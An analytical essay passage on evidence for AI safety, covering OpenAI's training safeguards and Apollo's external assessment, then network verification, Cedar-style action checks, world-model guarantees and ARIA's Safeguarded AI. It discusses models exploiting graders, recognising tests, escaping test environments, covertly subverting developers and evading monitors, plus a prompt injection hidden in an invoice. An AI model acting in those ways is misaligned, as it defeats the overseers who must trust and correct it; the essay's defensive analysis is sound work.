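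The guidelines are mostly a list of practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of them, and they fit under four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence that OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | Reviews of the training data by agents and people, and graders that penalise models for exploiting a test |
| The model behaves as intended | Alignment tests, with limits that block the run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested |
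| The model can't escape | Repeated attacks on the isolated test environments, using versions of the model from the training run |
| People will notice misbehaviour in time | Live monitoring that can pause the run, and records in write-once storage |

OpenAI also says that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders saw it, the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases them, and monitors would lose a source of evidence. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

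According to thezvi, the guidelines also ask for written dissents, a statement of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissents could work as defeaters if someone must answer them before the run continues. He thinks fully implementing the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because the safeguard's success doesn't remove the evidence that the attempt provides about the model.

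In Toulmin's terms, the proposal has plenty of data but few warrants, the reasons that connect data to a claim. Suppose a model passes every alignment test. To conclude that it will behave the same way during training, OpenAI needs a reason to think that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. That inference is weaker if the model can recognise tests. The limit on test recognition helps, but the documentation would still have to justify where OpenAI sets it.

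By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

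- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitors. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, the record may show no attempts only because nobody saw them. Apollo should therefore find out whether the monitors work before giving the clean record much weight.

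Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The reports will also list the questions Apollo could not assess. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

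## Properties of systems that learn or act on their own

The four claims that Apollo will assess are about a trained model, whose behavior no programmer wrote down. Its developers choose the data and the rewards, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. The earlier kinds of evidence came from comparing a specification with code or a design that people could read, but a trained model has no such text to compare.

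Suppose the bank lets customers type requests to an AI agent, which then calls `transfer`. A claim about this system can be about a learned network, such as "A small error in the input can't flip the fraud detector's answer." It can be about the actions the agent can take through the bank's interface, such as "No transfer above 500 dollars leaves without a person's approval." Or it can be about the effects of those actions on the world, such as "The customer can pay this month's rent." Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, because a perfectly stable network can still output a request for a forbidden transfer, and a permitted transfer can leave a customer unable to pay the rent.

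### What a proof about a network covers

A neural network is a mathematical function, so a program can prove things about it. The usual property is *local robustness*: for a given input and a margin ε, every input within ε of it gets the same answer. Here is a fraud detector with two hidden units, where x and y are scaled measurements of a payment, such as its size and how unusual the hour is:

```
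h1 = max(0, x + y)
h2 = max(0, x - y)
score = h1 - h2          flag the payment if score > 3.5
```

A payment with x = 3 and y = 1 scores 4 − 2 = 2 and goes through. Would it still go through if each measurement were off by up to 0.5? Infinitely many inputs lie in that range, so tests can't cover them. A verifier can instead pass whole ranges through the network:

```
x from 2.5 to 3.5      y from 0.5 to 1.5
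h1 from 3 to 5         h2 from 1 to 3
score from 3 - 3 = 0 to 5 - 1 = 4
```

The upper limit of 4 is above 3.5, so this attempt does not settle whether the property holds. The range is too wide because no single payment makes h1 equal to 5 and h2 equal to 1. A more precise method uses the fact that x + y and x − y are always positive here, so the score is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which lies between 1 and 3. This is below 3.5, so the payment always goes through and the property holds.

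If a unit's sum could be positive or negative, the verifier has to consider both cases. With 100 such units there may be 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, more than 10<sup>30</sup>, so verifiers use ranges that are quick to compute when possible and split cases only when necessary. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit of these methods at about a million neurons in specialised cases. The overview is undated, so its figure is a rough indication of scale and may not be the current record.

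A verifier can also establish a *Lipschitz constant*, a bound on how fast the output can change anywhere. In the example, changing each of the two measurements by at most δ changes the score by at most 2δ.

Neither result shows that an answer is right. If the detector wrongly approves a stolen payment, a robustness proof shows that it also wrongly approves all the similar ones. The proof also covers only changes within the margin, and a thief can make bigger ones. Language models pose another difficulty besides size. "Send the money" and "don't send the money" differ by one word but should lead to opposite actions, so the bank doesn't want similar inputs to always get similar outputs.

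### Checking each action before it happens

The bank can say much more about what its agent may do than about what happens inside it. Amazon's Cedar, the system for access rules mentioned earlier, can enforce such limits. Before an action, a program sends Cedar a request that states who wants to do what to which resource, plus other facts called the *context*. Cedar answers "allow" or "deny". It denies anything that no rule permits, and a single `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The bank's limit could look like this:

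```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant",
        action == Action::"transfer",
        resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 ||
       context.approvedByPerson };
```

The check allows a transfer of 300, but allows a transfer of 800 only with an approval. Its result depends only on the request, so it is the same whether the agent misread the customer or obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice.

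The wording of the rule determines whether a transfer with a missing field is blocked or allowed. If a request for 800 arrives without the approval field, Cedar can't evaluate the rule and skips it, so the transfer fails. If the bank had instead permitted all transfers and added a `forbid` rule for large ones without approval, Cedar would skip the `forbid` rule and the 800 would go out. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance if the bank declares which fields a request may lack.

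The rule supports the bank's claim only if every route to the money passes through the check, so the agent must not hold the database password. The approval must also come from a record that the agent can't write to, and the amount in the request must be the amount transferred. Even then, the agent can send 10,000 dollars as twenty transfers of 500. A daily limit would stop this, but the bank has to supply the day's total as part of the context, and two simultaneous requests could both read the old total, as in the TLA+ model.

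Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, proposes checking an agent's whole plan instead of one action at a time. The agent writes its plan as a small program in a restricted logical language, and nothing runs until an SMT solver has checked the plan against the company's business rules. In one example, a customer talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for 1 dollar. The rules define a set of acceptable deals, each consisting of a customer, a car model and a price, and the plan defines another set. The solver searches for a deal in the plan's set that is not in the acceptable set. The 1-dollar sale is such a deal, so the plan fails. A similar search can check whether private data could flow from the keyboard to the web.

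Meijer would reject every plan that the solver can't prove safe, because an agent can easily write another. That is sensible for a car sale, but less so when there is a deadline, such as a payroll due at noon. He also calls the scheme watertight, but only the proofs are. If a dealer forgot to specify a minimum price, a plan to sell the car for 1 dollar would still pass. His design also uses AI to translate the user's request into the specification, which reintroduces the risk of misreading the request.

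"The agent acts in the customer's interest" is hard to check. Suppose the agent moves 400 dollars into a savings account that pays better interest. Whether this serves the customer depends on next week's bills, how much she dislikes being short of cash, and perhaps a holiday she hasn't mentioned. The request contains none of this, and two sensible advisers might disagree even if it did. The bank can instead specify rules that a checker can test, such as "always leave 1,000 dollars in the current account" or "never choose an account with a higher fee than an otherwise identical one". These rules are worth having, but an agent could obey both and still give poor advice.

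### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

Claims about effects need a description of the world in which the actions take place. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the environment behaves and how the system affects it. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should include too many possibilities instead of too few.
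- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification. It also has to represent ignorance. For events where nobody can defend a single probability, the model should give a range.

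Suppose the agent moves spare cash into savings, rent of 800 dollars is due on Friday, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the rent payment fails. The world model gives these ranges for the customer's card spending before Friday:

```
more than 200:   probability between 1% and 3%
more than 400:   probability between 0.2% and 0.6%
```

If the agent leaves 1,000 in the account, the rent payment fails when other spending exceeds 200. The verifier must use the highest probability in the range for that event, 3%, so it rejects the plan. If the agent leaves 1,200, the probability of failure is at most 0.6% and the plan passes. The proof takes one line, but justifying the ranges is hard. If the landlord raises the rent to 1,300, the plan fails because the account holds too little, although the proof is still correct under its original assumptions.

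Most systems act repeatedly, so the verifier has to bound the risk over a long run. One way is a *certificate*, a function whose existence implies the property. Suppose a controller keeps a power grid away from a dangerous limit, and let d be the number of steps between the grid and that limit. In the world model, d rises by 1 each minute with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3. The certificate is V = (1/2)<sup>d</sup>, which equals 1 at the limit and shrinks as the grid moves away. Its average value after one minute is:

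```
2/3 × (1/2)^(d+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(d-1)
    = (1/2)^d × (1/3 + 2/3)
    = (1/2)^d
```

V therefore never rises on average. By a standard theorem, the chance of ever reaching the limit is at most the starting value of V. If the system starts at d = 10, that chance is at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Nobody could write V by hand for a real grid with thousands of variables. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 research plan for the British programme described below, Ammann therefore proposes *neural certificates*, where a network learns V and a small trusted program checks it. But the checker must then prove a property of that network for every state of the grid, so the limits on network size apply again.

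Another design in the plan avoids proving much about the learned controller. A monitor watches the system and hands control to a simpler backup when the main controller brings it too close to an unsafe state. Engineers then certify the combination. If they can prove that the backup recovers from every state in which the monitor might hand it control, they don't need to understand how the learned controller works. This may be the most practical route to a guarantee about effects, but it works only where a safe fallback exists, such as cutting demand on a power grid. It would not protect against a transfer to a thief's account, because no backup can get the money back.

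### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want guarantees of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They call provable safety "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". They argue that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, and that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and define guardrails that limit which actions can occur. In their view, people can then demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, even if nobody understands how the AI works. They add that no amount of intelligence makes a provably impossible act possible.

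Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world where AGI happens to turn out safe from one where people are extremely confident beforehand that it will be. They argue that only proof can provide that confidence. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, and the chips would not run uncertified programs.

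Most of these conclusions follow if the guardrails are right, and critics have focused on the premise that people can model the relevant systems precisely. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool to explore every state of a design for its landing computer. This gave strong evidence about the design but could not rule out a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

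Biology is much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, we would need to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a deliberately minimal cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and an infection can last for years. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on these proposals, compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

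Even a perfect model needs starting data. A self-driving car's software can't reliably determine how many people are nearby, let alone what they intend, because its sensors are noisy and parked vehicles can hide people from them. The bank's rent calculation is also missing data if the customer has an undisclosed debt to a friend.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physics changes. This seems the least pressing concern, since engineers still build bridges with Newton's laws. He also worries that the only provably safe designs would need infeasible amounts of computation, which is closer to the difficulty with cells.

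### Replies, and the turn to software

One reply is that a guarantee can be cautious instead of precise. A DNA synthesis machine doesn't have to simulate a body if it makes only sequences from a list of known harmless ones, and proving that it follows the list is feasible. But the machine would reject every new medicine until laboratory evidence supported adding it to the list, and the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. So the method can give a guarantee about effects when people will accept heavy restrictions, but it can't establish which new things are safe.

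Critics also note that drones and synthesis machines carry no such proofs today, although the proofs would be extremely valuable. Supporters reply that the past is a poor guide because proofs used to be too expensive, AI is making them cheap, and AI-equipped attackers will make them necessary. The results in Lean support the claim about cost. But cheaper proofs don't improve the world model, and the critics' strongest examples are about that model. An upper limit on a probability that is proved for the model is still only an estimate for the world.

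A third response is to ask for proofs about software only. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggests that people should stop planning to deploy their most powerful networks. Instead, they would use the networks to discover algorithms and then have them write what they have learned as formally verified code, a process called vericoding. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, we would ask him to write it as code rather than steer the rocket himself. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way.

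The conjecture is plausible for rocket guidance, where people can state the goal in equations. It is doubtful for recognising a tumour in a scan or a worried customer in a chat, because nobody has specified either task. Code that did either well might have to contain the network.

Tegmark's group is also working on Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app. Google DeepMind has since used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to prove several cryptographic guarantees of Signal's protocol in four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The work found no new flaws. The proof failed on older versions with known flaws, which is good evidence that the specification wasn't empty. The work covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and built on earlier verification by the Signal Foundation.

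The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports formally verified software but argues that it can't replace work on AI safety. It also argues that verified tools won't be able to compete with generally capable AI if they are built as an alternative to it. That seems right as long as companies can sell an agent that handles vague requests. Verified software can still limit the damage such agents do, for example by making the systems they might break into harder to attack.

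### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a 59-million-pound programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple founded. It began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

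In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled the plan to give £18 million to one team for machine learning. AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, so most of the abilities the team would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. The money went to tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann, who took over as director in spring 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

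ARIA also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. By December 2026, it was backing eight projects with 22 million pounds, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a further call for proposals, also described in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks teams to state the threats and assumptions behind each proof and has a separate team attack the finished software. This is a good design, given what testers found in CompCert and lean-zip.

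ARIA says it changed its plan because of the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change is not an admission that the critics were right about world models. Research on the mathematics of these models continues, and the programme still hopes to work on physical systems later. But its main effort no longer goes into demonstrating a guarantee that holds up in a power grid or a clinical trial, which would have answered the critics. Ammann accepts that trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the plan funds ways for people to examine them.

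### What the bank can claim about its agent

With the methods available now, the bank could support some claims about its agent and would have to narrow or drop others:

| Claim | Method | What the bank can support today |
|---|---|---|
| Small measurement errors don't change the fraud detector's answer on this payment | Network verification | The claim as it stands, if the network is small enough |
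| No transfer above 500 dollars leaves without a person's approval | Rules checked before each action | The claim as it stands, if no other route to the money exists and the agent can't forge approvals |
| The rent payment has at most a 1% chance of failing | World model, specification and verifier | A limit that holds in the model, with records of real payments as evidence for the model |
| The agent acts in the customer's interest | None | Narrower rules, and people's judgement of a sample of its decisions |

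The second claim gives the most assurance for the effort. It needs one short rule, properly separated passwords and a trustworthy record of approvals, and it still holds when a newer model replaces the agent's current one. The bank would have to redo a proof about the network, because the new model has different weights. For the rent, the bank could compare the predicted and actual failure rates every month and stop the automatic savings transfers if too many payments fail. For the customer's interest, it could ask customers a month after a transfer whether they would have made it themselves.
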